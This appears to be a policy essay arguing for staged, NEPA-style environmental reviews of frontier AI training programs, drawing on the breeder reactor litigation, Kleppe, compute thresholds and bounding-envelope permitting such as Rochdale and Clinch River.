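# Reviewing AI development programs in stages, on the model of tiered environmental assessment

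## Staged environmental review and the problem of unfinished AI systems

In a staged environmental review, an agency studies the effects of a large program broadly while it is still a plan, then makes narrower studies as particular projects take shape. Federal agencies in the United States have worked this way for about fifty years under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires them to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. They have applied the method to forests, transport routes and pest control, and also to research programs whose end product nobody could yet describe. Developers of the largest AI models are in much the same position as the managers of those research programs, because when they start to train a model, they do not know in any detail what it will be able to do.

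Staged review is one response to a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms to justify the trouble. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. A century later the harms are well known, but too much else depends on the car for anyone to change it quickly.

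Collingridge largely gave up on prediction and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake soon and undo it cheaply. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that ease of correction costs money, and in 1908 nobody could have put a price on monitoring for a kind of pollution that nobody expected. Someone who can predict nothing cannot tell which path is easiest to correct or how much to pay for that ease. Croy concluded that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, with reliable predictions arriving gradually. Staged review depends on Croy being right about that, because the first review would have nothing in it if all the knowledge came at the end.

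Knowledge arrives much faster for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of cases and finds that regulators often coped well with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine, for example, still emits gases that chemists understand. Regulators had more trouble where the causal mechanism was new, where the harm depended on how people responded, or where the technology offered "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities. General-purpose AI arguably has all of these problems. The article also argues that impact assessment has rarely guided decisions about risk in advance and has often been reduced to procedure.

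### How NEPA works

NEPA applies when a federal agency proposes a "major Federal action" such as building a dam, adopting a forest plan, funding a research program or granting a permit that a private company needs. The agency reviews the action at one of three levels. At the lowest level, a categorical exclusion, the agency makes no separate study because it has already determined that actions of that class normally have no significant effect. At the next level, the agency writes a short public document called an environmental assessment, in which it either finds no significant impact or concludes that it must write a full study. It must write that full study, called an environmental impact statement, whenever it can reasonably foresee a significant effect. The statement must cover the likely effects, unavoidable harms, alternatives, and any irretrievable commitment of resources (a step that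 uses something up or permanently closes off an option).

Under the U.S. Code, an agency must prepare an environmental assessment when the significance of an effect is "unknown", unless an exclusion applies, so uncertainty about a new technology does not by itself excuse the agency from reviewing it. But the agency need not do new scientific research unless that research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are reasonable. Anyone copying the law for AI would have to think hard about this limit on research, because finding out what a model can do nearly always takes new experiments.

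The leading case on how much NEPA requires is the Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), which concerned a proposed ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. The US Forest Service handled such resorts in three steps. It first studied whether a resort was feasible, and for Sandy Butte it wrote an impact statement comparing five levels of development, from none to 16 lifts and 10,500 skiers at a time. Next it would choose a developer and issue a permit, which gave no right to build. Construction could start only after the Service had done a further environmental analysis and approved the developer's master plan.

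The impact statement disclosed the expected harm to the valley's mule deer herd. State game officials thought the herd might shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated about 15 percent. Opponents sued, and an appeals court ruled that the Service needed a developed plan for limiting the damage before it could grant the permit. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The justices held that NEPA requires an agency to discuss ways of reducing harm in enough detail for a fair evaluation, but does not require it to adopt any of them. The Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost, because the statute "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

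This is weaker than many people expect of an environmental law. A faithful copy of it would let an AI developer publish an alarming study and carry on, unless some other law provided a power to stop the program. The Court did think the procedure would affect decisions, because it puts pressure on officials, gives outsiders something to respond to, and keeps an agency from discovering an important effect only after "resources have been committed or the die otherwise cast".

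### Programmatic review and tiering

The ski resort was a single project that an agency decided in steps. Agencies do the same with whole programs. *Effective Use of Programmatic NEPA Reviews* (2014) is the standard account of how they do it. It is guidance from the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which advises the president and federal agencies on NEPA. A programmatic review is any broad review of a policy, plan, program or series of projects. Tiering means building a later, narrower review on it, so that nobody has to study a settled question again.

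The Department of Agriculture's campaign against the gypsy moth, whose caterpillars strip trees of their leaves, is a simple example of staged review. The department assessed the risks of each approved insecticide to human health and wildlife in one national impact statement. It left to each local project whatever depended on the place: the dose, the number of sprayings, and whether especially sensitive people lived nearby. An official who wants to spray a particular wood can cite the national statement on toxicity and focus the local review on conditions there.

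The later review may rely on the earlier one only where the action was anticipated and analyzed in enough depth there. If it was, the agency asks at the second stage whether the project has a *new* significant effect that the first review did not cover, rather than whether it has any significant effect, which the first review may already have reported. For this to work, the broad document must state clearly which decisions it supports and which it defers, and preferably what event will trigger the next review.

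Agencies have often been unclear about when and where they will take up the issues they defer. CEQ recounts that a 2003 task force heard complaints of a "shell game", and that some people feared the deferred issues would never be addressed. The task force also found that the agencies with the most specific broad reviews had the greatest difficulty keeping them current. Both findings make the method hard to apply to AI, where a vague first review would invite the same complaints about deferral and a precise one might be out of date within months.

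Another mismatch is that most tiering moves from a large area to a smaller one within it, while an AI program has no sites in that sense. A later review would cover the same model in a more finished state. The better precedent is a provision in CEQ's old regulations that let agencies organize a broad review "by stage of technological development" when the program was federal research on a new technology. The provision has roots in the 1970s litigation over the breeder reactor.

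### The stages of a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer first plans how big the model will be, what data it will learn from, and how much computing to use. Engineers train a series of small models and extrapolate from them. They can forecast the large model's *loss*, a measure of its average error in predicting the next piece of text, fairly well, but they know much less about which tasks it will be able to do. At this point the developer can still change almost everything about the model, including whether to train it. The spending is harder to change, since the company may have ordered the chips and signed for the data center a year or more earlier, with several future models in mind.

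The main training run comes next. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve its predictions. Engineers can watch the prediction error fall, change the mix of data, or stop the run, but they usually cannot change the basic design without starting again, and they cannot recover the computing time already used.

During the training run, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at that point. A checkpoint is the closest thing in AI to a half-built dam that an inspector can walk around in. Evaluators can test it while training continues or is paused, and engineers can return to it if something goes wrong later, so stopping a run does not necessarily waste the work already done. However, a raw checkpoint tends to look less capable than it is, because it has learned to continue text but may be bad at following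 instructions. A low score on a test of computer hacking, for example, can mean that the model lacks the skill or only that the test did not bring it out. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving the checkpoint a little extra training before they test it, but this takes time and they may still miss something.

The model becomes useful during post-training, when engineers train it on examples of good answers, reward it for solving problems, and connect it to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. These steps can add a great deal of ability and use a large share of the total computing. Tests are much more informative once post-training is well along. The developer can still change how the model behaves, which requests it refuses and what tools it has, but removing knowledge that the model picked up in the main training run is harder. A company can also repeat post-training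 on the same base model any number of times, and each round produces a model slightly different from the one evaluators last saw.

The company's own staff normally start using a model before its public release, often to write code or do research on the next model. Internal use provides the first evidence from real work. The company can cut off access within minutes, but it cannot as easily undo what the model has already done, such as writing code that is now part of other systems. For some risks, such as a model misbehaving with access to the company's computers or a thief copying the weights, internal use matters more than release, and a review at release would come too late.

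A developer's control over a model after release depends on how the model is released. The company can restrict, retrain or switch off a model that customers reach through its servers. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and the company cannot recall the copies. Knowledge of the model is incomplete even at this stage, because users find uses that the evaluators never tried.

AI development follows both of Collingridge's curves, with knowledge rising and freedom to change falling, but neither curve is smooth. Much of the spending is fixed before the first test, yet a hosted model remains easier to alter after release than a built highway. Reviews would therefore do more good just before steps that are hard to reverse than at even intervals, provided that there is something to learn by then.

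### What the law covers now

No American environmental law requires a private company to review its model in this way. NEPA binds federal agencies. Since Congress amended it in 2023, it has expressly excluded private projects that receive little or no federal money, as well as those that have little or no federal involvement and whose outcome an agency cannot control. A company that trains a model with its own money needs no federal decision to begin.

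A government project would be different. *So You Want to Ignore an Environmental Law*, from the permitting newsletter Green Tape, concluded that the "Manhattan Project for AI" called for by a congressional commission would trigger NEPA and many other environmental laws. But the article was concerned with building enormous data centers quickly, and a NEPA review of such a project would more naturally deal with power, water and emissions than with what the trained model might do.

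CEQ's binding NEPA regulations, including the provision on stages of technological development, are no longer in force. They dated from 1978 and rested on an executive order that President Carter had signed in 1977. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025. CEQ thought it might have no authority to bind other agencies without the order, and it issued an interim rule in February 2025 to remove the regulations. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final, without changes, and took effect on January 8, 2026.

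CEQ has also withdrawn the 2014 guidance on programmatic reviews but keeps a copy on its website for historical purposes. The withdrawal was probably part of a batch that, according to the Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026), took effect on June 29, 2026. CEQ plans to review the documents in that batch and may update and reissue some of them.

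The statute remains in force. Agencies must still write impact statements and assessments. The 2023 amendments added programmatic reviews to the text of the law and require an agency to re-evaluate a review's analysis before relying on it after five years. But agencies no longer share a common set of regulations. Each follows its own procedures, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that several departments have moved from formal regulations to guidance that they can revise more easily. In the 2025 *Seven County* case, the Supreme Court also told judges to defer more to agencies' choices about their reviews. A designer of AI reviews can still borrow from the 1978 regulations and the 2014 guidance, which cover the subject in the most detail, though neither is current law.

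AI policy has included a different form of impact assessment for some years. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and colleagues, 2018) drew partly on environmental practice in proposing that public agencies assess automated decision systems, tell the public about them before acquiring them, and let outside researchers examine them. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Andrew Selbst hoped that assessments would make companies think about social harm early and leave records that policymakers could learn from. He also warned that companies would tend to shape the assessments to suit their own interests. This work mostly concerned systems about to be used for a known job, such as scoring applicants for a benefit. An assessor can then ask who the applicants are and what happens to those scored wrongly. These questions are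 hard to apply at the start of a frontier training run, because the model has no particular job yet and so no identifiable group of applicants.

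## When the first review is due

In the early 1970s, American judges first had to decide when an unfinished technology needs a review, in a lawsuit over a nuclear reactor, the liquid metal fast breeder. Ordinary reactors burn uranium-235, which is rare. A breeder surrounds its core with uranium-238, which is far more common, and neutrons escaping the core turn some of it into plutonium that other reactors can burn. Engineers expected a typical breeder to make enough plutonium in about ten years to refuel itself and supply a second reactor of similar size. It would also leave waste that stayed dangerous for hundreds of years.

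### The breeder reactor case

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then both promoted and licensed nuclear power, had built several experimental breeders in the 1950s. In 1968 it issued a ten-volume plan, scheduled to 1980, to perfect the technology and create a private industry able to sell it. In June 1971 President Nixon made it a national goal to have a working demonstration plant by 1980. The program received $90.3 million in fiscal 1971 and $130 million in fiscal 1972, and the AEC expected future federal spending to pass $2 billion. *NEPA Evaluation of Technological Research and Development Programs*, a 1974 note in the Urban Law Annual, reports that the AEC expected utilities to build 49 commercial breeders in the 1980s, 453 in the 1990s and 733 in the following decade.

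A group of scientists sued the AEC in May 1971, asking only for an impact statement on the breeder reactor program as a whole. The AEC already accepted that it had to write one for each major test facility and demonstration plant. *Challenging the environmental impact of a major long-range agency program* (1971), a comment on the suit in the Environmental Law Reporter, compared the breeder with the American supersonic airliner, which had just lost its funding after years of work. The comment argued that an earlier review of the airliner might have saved time and money, and that nobody could count on Congress to stop the next such project after spending large sums on it.

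The scientists at first lost *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in 1972. The judge ruled that the breeder reactor program was still research, that it might never pay, and that it would not significantly affect the environment until somebody built the demonstration plant. But he was uneasy about the question. He told the scientists' lawyer that nobody needed an impact statement for E = mc² and that the law surely required one long before the country had a thousand breeders, and he wanted to know when between those two points it was due.

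In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed the district judge. By then the AEC had offered several inconsistent defenses. It said that NEPA covered only individual facilities, that each facility's impact statement would discuss the whole program anyway, and that it was preparing a separate "environmental survey" of the program, which might or might not follow NEPA's procedures. It also said that a statement on the whole program would be premature, because the breeder reactor's future was so remote and speculative that the agency would have "to look into the crystal ball".

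Judge J. Skelly Wright, who wrote the opinion, replied that the AEC had been looking into one for years. Its cost-benefit analysis of the breeder included projections through and beyond the year 2000, which it used to persuade Congress to pay for the program and to plan fuel production. The analysis did not try to quantify environmental costs or benefits, though the agency had most of what it needed to do so. Its statement on the first demonstration plant estimated the radioactive waste that one commercial plant would produce in a year and the land needed to store it, and other AEC studies estimated how many plants there would be. Multiplying the two would give a rough national total. The AEC conceded in the lawsuit that it expected some 600,000 cubic feet of high-level waste by 2000, but the demonstration plant's impact statement did not include that figure.

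This reply did not depend on the forecasts being right. An agency that used a forecast of benefits to ask for money could not dismiss as meaningless a forecast of harm from the same data. Wright did not ask for a statement as precise as a traffic study for a new highway, and he thought an honest one would say which effects were unknown. The AEC could amend the statement as the work went on.

### The four timing factors

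Wright still had to answer the trial judge's question about timing. He faced the difficulty that Collingridge would later describe: an early statement could offer only generalities, and a late one would come after the money already spent had become a reason to go ahead. He told agencies to weigh four things:

1. how likely the technology is to succeed commercially, and how soon;
2. how much meaningful information exists about its effects, and about the alternatives and theirs;
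3. how far the program is making irretrievable commitments and closing off options as it proceeds;
4. how severe the environmental effects will be if the technology does succeed.

He found that all four called for an immediate statement. The AEC was confident of success and had a detailed schedule. It had the waste estimates and had studied other energy sources. It was spending more than $100 million a year and admitted that this had slowed work on competing technologies, including other kinds of breeder. The hazards were among the most serious of any federal program.

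The third factor covers research choices as well as physical construction. Wright reasoned that a country with a limited research budget chooses its future power plants when it chooses which designs to study, because the neglected designs will not be ready when they are needed. The fourth factor is the harm that would result if the technology works. An agency therefore cannot discount that harm because the project may fail, since it has already counted that doubt under the first factor.

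The agency makes the initial judgment. The court wanted each agency with a long-term technology program to check regularly, "perhaps" once a year, whether a statement was due, and to write down its reasons whenever it decided to wait. The written reasons would show that officials had considered the question, and would give a judge something to examine besides arguments lawyers made up later. This requirement is probably the easiest part of the decision to copy, and under it a developer that chose to wait would have to say what it was waiting to learn.

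The court did not stop the program, and the scientists had not asked it to. The AEC circulated a draft program statement in 1974, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over its research the next year, published the final version in December 1975. The new agency concluded that research should continue, but that too many questions about safety, waste and safeguarding plutonium remained open to approve commercial use. It put off that decision until about 1986. President Carter, who feared that a trade in plutonium would spread nuclear weapons, tried in 1977 to cancel the demonstration plant planned for Clinch River, Tennessee. Congress kept funding the plant until 1983, when it refused further money as costs climbed. Utilities built none of the 49 breeders forecast for the 1980s.

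It would be hard to show that the impact statement caused this outcome. Costs, cheap uranium, slower growth in electricity demand and Carter's policy on weapons explain much of it. The outcome also casts doubt on the court's treatment of the first factor. Wright considered commercial use "far from speculative", largely because the people running the program were sure of it, and they were wrong. A first review that relies on promoters' forecasts will sometimes study developments that never happen. That drawback seems tolerable when the study costs very little compared with the program.

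### From the four factors to the 1978 rule

CEQ adopted the court's approach within two months. The Environmental Law Reporter's *CEQ Issues Revised NEPA Guidelines* (1973) describes guidelines with a four-part test and periodic checks. Under these guidelines, agencies had to give written reasons for not preparing a statement, and to review and update those reasons. Some agencies and judges treated the guidelines only as advice, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *New Rules for the NEPA Process* (1979), and CEQ replaced them with binding regulations in November 1978.

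The new regulations' provision on reviews by stage of technological development was shorter. It covered research and demonstration programs for technologies that could significantly affect the environment if applied. As it stood in the regulations of the Council on Environmental Quality (2011), it required an agency to have its statement available before investment or commitment reached a stage "likely to determine subsequent development or restrict later alternatives". It did not mention the other three factors, so the statement was due before options closed, whatever the agency knew by then.

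CEQ rescinded that provision along with the rest of its NEPA regulations, effective April 11, 2025, according to the White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026).

### *Kleppe* and the need for a proposal

Three years after the breeder case, the Supreme Court took away much of the judges' power to use the four factors. The dispute concerned coal in the Northern Great Plains, an area of about 90,000 square miles across Wyoming, Montana and the Dakotas. Environmental groups wanted the Interior Department to write one impact statement for the whole region before it let companies open more mines there. The department had an impact statement for its national coal-leasing program, and it wrote separate ones for local mining plans. It had also studied the region but had no plan for developing it.

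Judge Wright had written the appeals court's opinion in this case too. He thought the department was "contemplating" a regional program, and he used his four factors to decide whether it should start an impact statement. Two of them, the information available and the severity of the effects, already weighed in favor of starting one. The other two were unclear, so the court told the department to report back within 30 days of finishing its regional study.

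The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). NEPA requires a statement when an agency makes a recommendation or report on a *proposal* for major federal action, and the law "mentions nothing about a balancing of factors", so courts had no authority to require one earlier by weighing factors of their own. The majority also objected that, without a regional plan, nobody could say how much mining there would be, so a regional statement would have had no definite action to analyze and no alternatives to compare with it.

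The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the four factors as a way for judges to order a statement before a proposal exists, but it did not overrule the 1973 breeder decision. It even cited that decision with apparent approval on a different point, that an agency may need a statement before it permits private activity. The Court agreed that an agency must consider pending proposals together if their effects on a region would add up. It also said, in a footnote, that agencies have duties to consider the environment while a proposal is taking shape, but a court can step in only once the proposal is made.

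Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with much of the opinion but objected to that last limit. He argued that if courts must wait for the formal proposal, officials will already have made up their minds, and ordering them to write a statement then invites them to justify their decision. Marshall would have kept the four-factor test for a small class of cases in which eventual action was likely and the danger of waiting was great.

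It is less clear what the Court would have done with the breeder itself. The AEC had a published plan, a schedule and money from Congress, and it openly called the breeder a program. The Environmental Law Reporter's *NEPA Off the Top* (1976) called it "far from clear" that the justices would have rejected the test in those circumstances. That seems right, though the Court later rejected one of the two grounds for the 1973 ruling. Wright had treated the AEC's yearly budget requests as proposals for legislation, but in 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Andrus v. Sierra Club* that budget requests do not need impact statements. The other ground, that developing the breeder was itself a major federal action, did not depend on the budget.

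For AI reviews, *Kleppe* is most useful as a warning about vague triggers. A rule that starts when a company "contemplates" a model would lead to arguments about what its executives had in mind. A rule that starts when the company announces a proposal would let the company choose when the review is due. The trigger needs to be an event that outsiders can date and that the company cannot easily avoid, such as the board's approval of a training budget or the signing of a large computing contract.

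### When research counts as a program

Courts then had to apply these ideas to biotechnology, where the government was funding or approving many separate research projects rather than building one machine. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned the outdoor release of genetically engineered organisms in research it supported, and wrote an impact statement for its guidelines. In 1978 it let its director waive the ban. The director later approved three releases, two of which never took place. For the third, scientists at Berkeley planned to spray crops with bacteria altered so they no longer helped frost form.

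In the D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), Judge Wright upheld an order stopping the Berkeley experiment until NIH had assessed it properly. An expert committee had approved the plan by 19 votes to 0, after the scientists cut the test from six sites to one. But its recorded discussion of whether the bacteria might spread was a single sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' application. The committee predicted that few living cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival, but did not address what might happen if some survived.

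The plaintiffs also wanted a statement covering all such releases, but had less success. The court held that the 1978 waiver power had not committed NIH to anything, since the director could still refuse each request. It also declined to order a program statement when careful review of each experiment might be enough. But it said NIH had to *consider* writing one and explain its decision, because a stream of applications was coming for a technology with unknown effects. Wright cited his breeder opinion on this point, so at least that part of it survived *Kleppe* in his own court. Judge MacKinnon, also on the panel, thought a program statement would be a mistake. He wrote that genetic engineering was too young and had too many possible uses, and that opponents would use the process to cause delay.

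Two years later, in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng* (1987), the same court, the D.C. Circuit, limited what counts as a program. The plaintiffs wanted an impact statement on the Agriculture Department's research into animal productivity, which they said favored bigger, faster-growing animals. The work ranged from embryo transfer in cattle to tick control. The department approved each project separately, and one project's success did not necessarily change the others. The judges held that a common goal does not turn such work into a program, and that a research objective is not a proposal. But they said research organized around one theme, such as raising animals in close confinement, might qualify.

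An AI company's general research falls somewhere between these cases. Dozens of teams trying out ways to make models reason better look like the projects in *Lyng*, but a training run with a budget, a start date, reserved chips and a product that depends on it looks much more like the breeder reactor program.

### Applying the factors to a training run

A competent developer that starts a large training run will almost always end up with a working model, and within months rather than a decade. The model is less certain to reach the abilities its developer hopes for, but developers, like the AEC, have published targets. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the goals of an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can miss such a target, but it would have trouble arguing that the result was too speculative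 to discuss.

A developer also has information before the run starts, from its small test models, its previous large model, and forecasts whose accuracy varies a good deal with what they predict. It often uses such forecasts to support its requests. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected very powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and urged the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new electric power for the industry by 2027. Wright's reply to the AEC applies well here, because a forecast good enough to justify building power plants is also good enough for a first look at the harm the model might do, with the uncertain parts marked as uncertain.

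The comparison is weaker on irretrievable commitments. A half-built breeder reactor has little use except as a breeder, while a data center can train a different model, train the same one more slowly, or serve existing customers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in February 2026 to expect $175 billion to $185 billion of capital spending that year, mostly on servers and data centers, which is many times the cost of the whole breeder program even after adjusting for inflation. Building on this scale commits a company to using a great deal of computing and earning the money back, but not to a particular model. The company commits to a model in steps, first when engineers fix the design and data, and then when they start the main run.

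The severity of the effects is the most disputed of the four factors. Several developers say in their safety policies that they test whether their models can help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Because this factor assumes that the technology works, a company cannot dismiss those harms by saying that its next model may perform worse than expected. It can reasonably argue in a review that safeguards it adds later will prevent them, but that argument is a poor reason for not holding the review.

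On balance, the factors favor a first review before the main run begins, while the company can still change the model's size and data. A review before the company orders the chips would come before more of the money is committed, but it would have to cover several models that nobody has designed yet. Checks would need to be more frequent than the court's yearly one, because the breeder program had a ten-year schedule, while an AI company can plan, train and release a model between annual checks.

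### A compute threshold as the trigger

Lawmakers working on AI have mostly preferred numerical thresholds to balancing tests. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations (FLOP), and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Developers whose models cross these thresholds take on duties such as notifying a regulator. A similar threshold could determine when a first review is due.

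A computing threshold would avoid most of the trouble in *Kleppe*, because no one would need to argue over what anyone contemplated. Developers know roughly how much computing a run will use, because they have to book the chips, and an auditor can check the figure. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. The chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

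The law has to count *planned* computing, though. If the same company plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶, the run will cross the threshold a fifth of the way through, about a month after the company has fixed the design. A review that began then would come after the decisions that the 1978 rule was meant to catch.

Computing use is a fair guide to how much money a company has committed, but it is only a rough guide to two of the four factors, how dangerous the model will be and how much anyone knows about it. A routine successor to a well-understood model may exceed the threshold, while a smaller model trained on unusual biological data falls below it. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If engineers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run at one-eighth of the threshold produces what once took a run at the full threshold.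 A developer can also add much of a model's ability after the main training run, in post-training, or by having a small model learn from a large one's answers.

So the threshold works better as a floor than as the whole test. A first review would be automatic above it. A developer with a serious program below it could do what the court asked of the AEC, which was to check regularly whether a review is due and give written reasons if it decides to wait. Developers would still have some room for judgment and evasion, but only on the smaller runs.

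### Why a single review does poorly

Even a perfect trigger for a single review leaves a problem, which can be illustrated by a simple invented model. Suppose a program runs from time 0 to time 1, and information about its effects grows steadily, so that reviewers know a share *t* of it at time *t*. Decisions close at the same rate, leaving a share 1 − *t* open. A single review at time *t* can improve only the decisions still open, using only what is known by then, so its value is *t*(1 − *t*).

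If people made every decision at the last possible moment, using everything known by then, the total would be 1/2, the most any number of reviews could achieve. With several reviews, each decision benefits from the latest review held before that decision closes.

| Reviews | Held at | Value | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, early | 0.1 | 0.09 | 18% |
| One, halfway | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
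| One, late | 0.9 | 0.09 | 18% |
| Two | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Three | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.375 | 75% |

The early review comes before nearly every decision but provides almost no useful information, while the late one is informative but comes after nearly all the decisions have been made. A single review does best at the halfway point, where it achieves half of the maximum possible benefit. In general, *n* evenly spaced reviews achieve *n*/(*n* + 1) of the maximum, and even spacing is the best arrangement under these assumptions. The second review adds 17 percentage points, the third about 8 and the fifth about 3, so if the expense and delay of each review cancel out 4 points of benefit, the best number of reviews is four.

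Real programs progress less evenly than the smooth curve, so a review just before the main training run, or just before a company publishes a model's weights, would be worth more than the curve indicates.

The model also changes the answer to the trial judge's question of 1972. A program's only review should come halfway through. If two more reviews are certain to follow, the first should come a quarter of the way through, even though reviewers will know only half as much as they would at the midpoint, because it no longer has to settle everything. The right date for the first review therefore depends on whether the later ones will happen. A developer that promises three reviews and holds only the first gets 0.19 out of a possible 0.5, less than it would have got from a single review at the midpoint.

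## Setting outer limits on a system that does not exist yet

A review held before the main training run has to assess a model that does not exist yet. The Supreme Court raised a similar difficulty in *Kleppe* about assessing coal mining without a regional plan. Planners of business parks, wind farms and nuclear plants deal with this problem by using a bounding envelope. The developer sets a maximum for each undecided feature, reviewers assess the largest project that fits, and the permit forbids anything larger. Anything the developer builds within those limits should do no more harm than the project the reviewers assessed.

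### The Rochdale envelope

The British version takes its name from a dispute over Kingsway, a business park planned for about 170 hectares of mostly open land between the town of Rochdale and the M62 motorway. In February 1998 the developers applied for permission in "bare outline", leaving every detail of the design for later approval. They expected the park to take about 15 years to complete and could not know what its tenants would want. They supplied a masterplan and a schedule of about 357,000 square meters of floor space, but only as illustrations. Consultants studied the environmental effects of the park shown in these illustrations. The council granted permission, stated that it was not approving the masterplan, and told the developers to submit a new layout.

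Local residents sued, and Mr Justice Sullivan of the High Court quashed the permission in *R. v Rochdale M.B.C* (1999), usually called *Tew*. The consultants had assessed the park shown in the masterplan, but nothing obliged the developers to build it. Sullivan suggested that the consultants could instead assess a range of possible sizes, and the council could then impose conditions to keep the development within that range.

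The developers came back that summer with limits for each of 20 plots. The largest building, on plot T, would be a warehouse of 80,412 square meters, 25 meters high, with 804 parking spaces. Its colors, materials and landscaping remained open. This time the council tied the permission to the masterplan and capped building heights on every plot. One of the residents, Milne, sued again, arguing that the law required a description of the actual design. Milne's lawyer added that studying a "worst case" was no substitute, because the regulations required a description of the *likely* effects.

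Sullivan (2000), in *Regina v Rochdale Metropolitan Borough Council ex parte Milne*, rejected both arguments. Detailed drawings of every building would have made the environmental statement "an immensely detailed work of fiction", because no tenant had yet asked for any of the buildings. A project could evolve over many years if the application set clear limits, the assessment allowed for whatever might happen within them, and the council imposed conditions to enforce those limits. The council could still demand more detail, or refuse permission, if the developers left too much open.

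The worst case in *Milne* was fairly mild. For the undecided details, the consultants assumed the lowest standards that a reasonable planning authority would accept, and for construction noise and dust they assumed the legal minimum. Sullivan let them assume that other authorities would control emissions and waste with reasonable competence. He also saw no need to study a "rainbow coloured" warehouse, since the council was unlikely to approve one. This approach depends heavily on competent regulators at later stages, who are much scarcer for AI models than for warehouses.

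The Planning Inspectorate, which examines applications for the largest infrastructure projects in England and Wales, turned the two judgments into a general method. The Planning Inspectorate's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects* (2018) advised developers and their assessors to work roughly as follows:

1. The developer lists what is undecided, such as the type and number of turbines in an offshore wind farm, and explains why it cannot decide yet.
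2. It sets a maximum, and sometimes a minimum, for each of these features.
3. For each kind of effect, the assessors find the values within the limits that would do the most harm, and they assess those.
4. They check whether effects that are minor separately, such as noise and air pollution, become serious when they fall on the same people or animals.
5. The developer puts the same limits in the draft consent order, so that the final project cannot go beyond what the assessors studied.

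The third step takes the most judgment, because different effects can have different worst cases. A few very tall turbines may do the most damage to the view, while many smaller ones, which would need more foundations, might do more damage to the seabed. The assessment has to cover both designs, even though only one could be built.

The Planning Inspectorate withdrew this advice note on July 27, 2026, and replaced it with a shorter section in its general advice on environmental assessment. The law firm TLT's *More updates to PINS' advice* reports that the new text keeps the envelope but is stricter about flexibility and warns developers against describing a project too broadly to assess. The Inspectorate had also told the developers of an unrelated solar farm that the envelope did not excuse inadequate surveys. TLT worried that officials who read such warnings too cautiously would defeat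 the envelope's purpose.

### A nuclear site without a reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same idea when a power company wants approval for a site before it has chosen a reactor. The company submits a "plant parameter envelope", which sets outer limits on the plant's design, and the NRC issues an early site permit if the site is suitable for a plant within those limits. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, applied for one in 2016 at Clinch River, the planned site of the breeder reactor that Congress abandoned in 1983.

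TVA based its envelope on four designs for small reactors. According to the NRC's *Issued Early Site Permit*, the agency would judge the site against a "surrogate" plant with the bounding values. Such a plant can combine the height of one design with the water use of another, so it may be worse in total than anything a manufacturer sells. The NRC's *Clinch River Nuclear Site Early Site Permit*, which took effect in December 2019 and lasts 20 years, includes these limits:

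| Feature | Bounding value |
|---|---|
| Height of the tallest main building | 160 feet |
| Depth of the foundations | 138 feet |
| Heat output of one reactor core | 800 megawatts |
| Heat output of the whole site | 2,420 megawatts |
| Water taken in to replace cooling losses | 25,608 gallons a minute |
| Solid radioactive waste | 5,000 cubic feet a year |
| Workers on site during construction | 2,200 |

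The permit also lists work for whoever later applies to build, such as searching for cavities in the rock under the foundations. Nuclear plants in the United States normally need emergency plans for an area extending about ten miles from the plant. The permit lets TVA plan for a much smaller area, in one version only as far as the site boundary, if TVA shows that an accident at the chosen reactor would release no more radioactive material than the permit's table allows and that the resulting doses meet set criteria.

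TVA eventually chose the BWRX-300, a reactor that was not among those used to set the envelope. It produces 870 megawatts of heat, against a limit of 800. The NRC's *Site Characteristics and Site Parameters* (2026) records that TVA requested eleven variances from the envelope. The NRC's staff accepted the extra 70 megawatts because the site would still be far below its total of 2,420. The reactor would also release more of some radioactive substances than the envelope allowed, which the staff accepted because doses to the public would stay within legal limits. In routine liquid releases, for example, the substances that cause most of the dose were many orders of magnitude below their bounding values.

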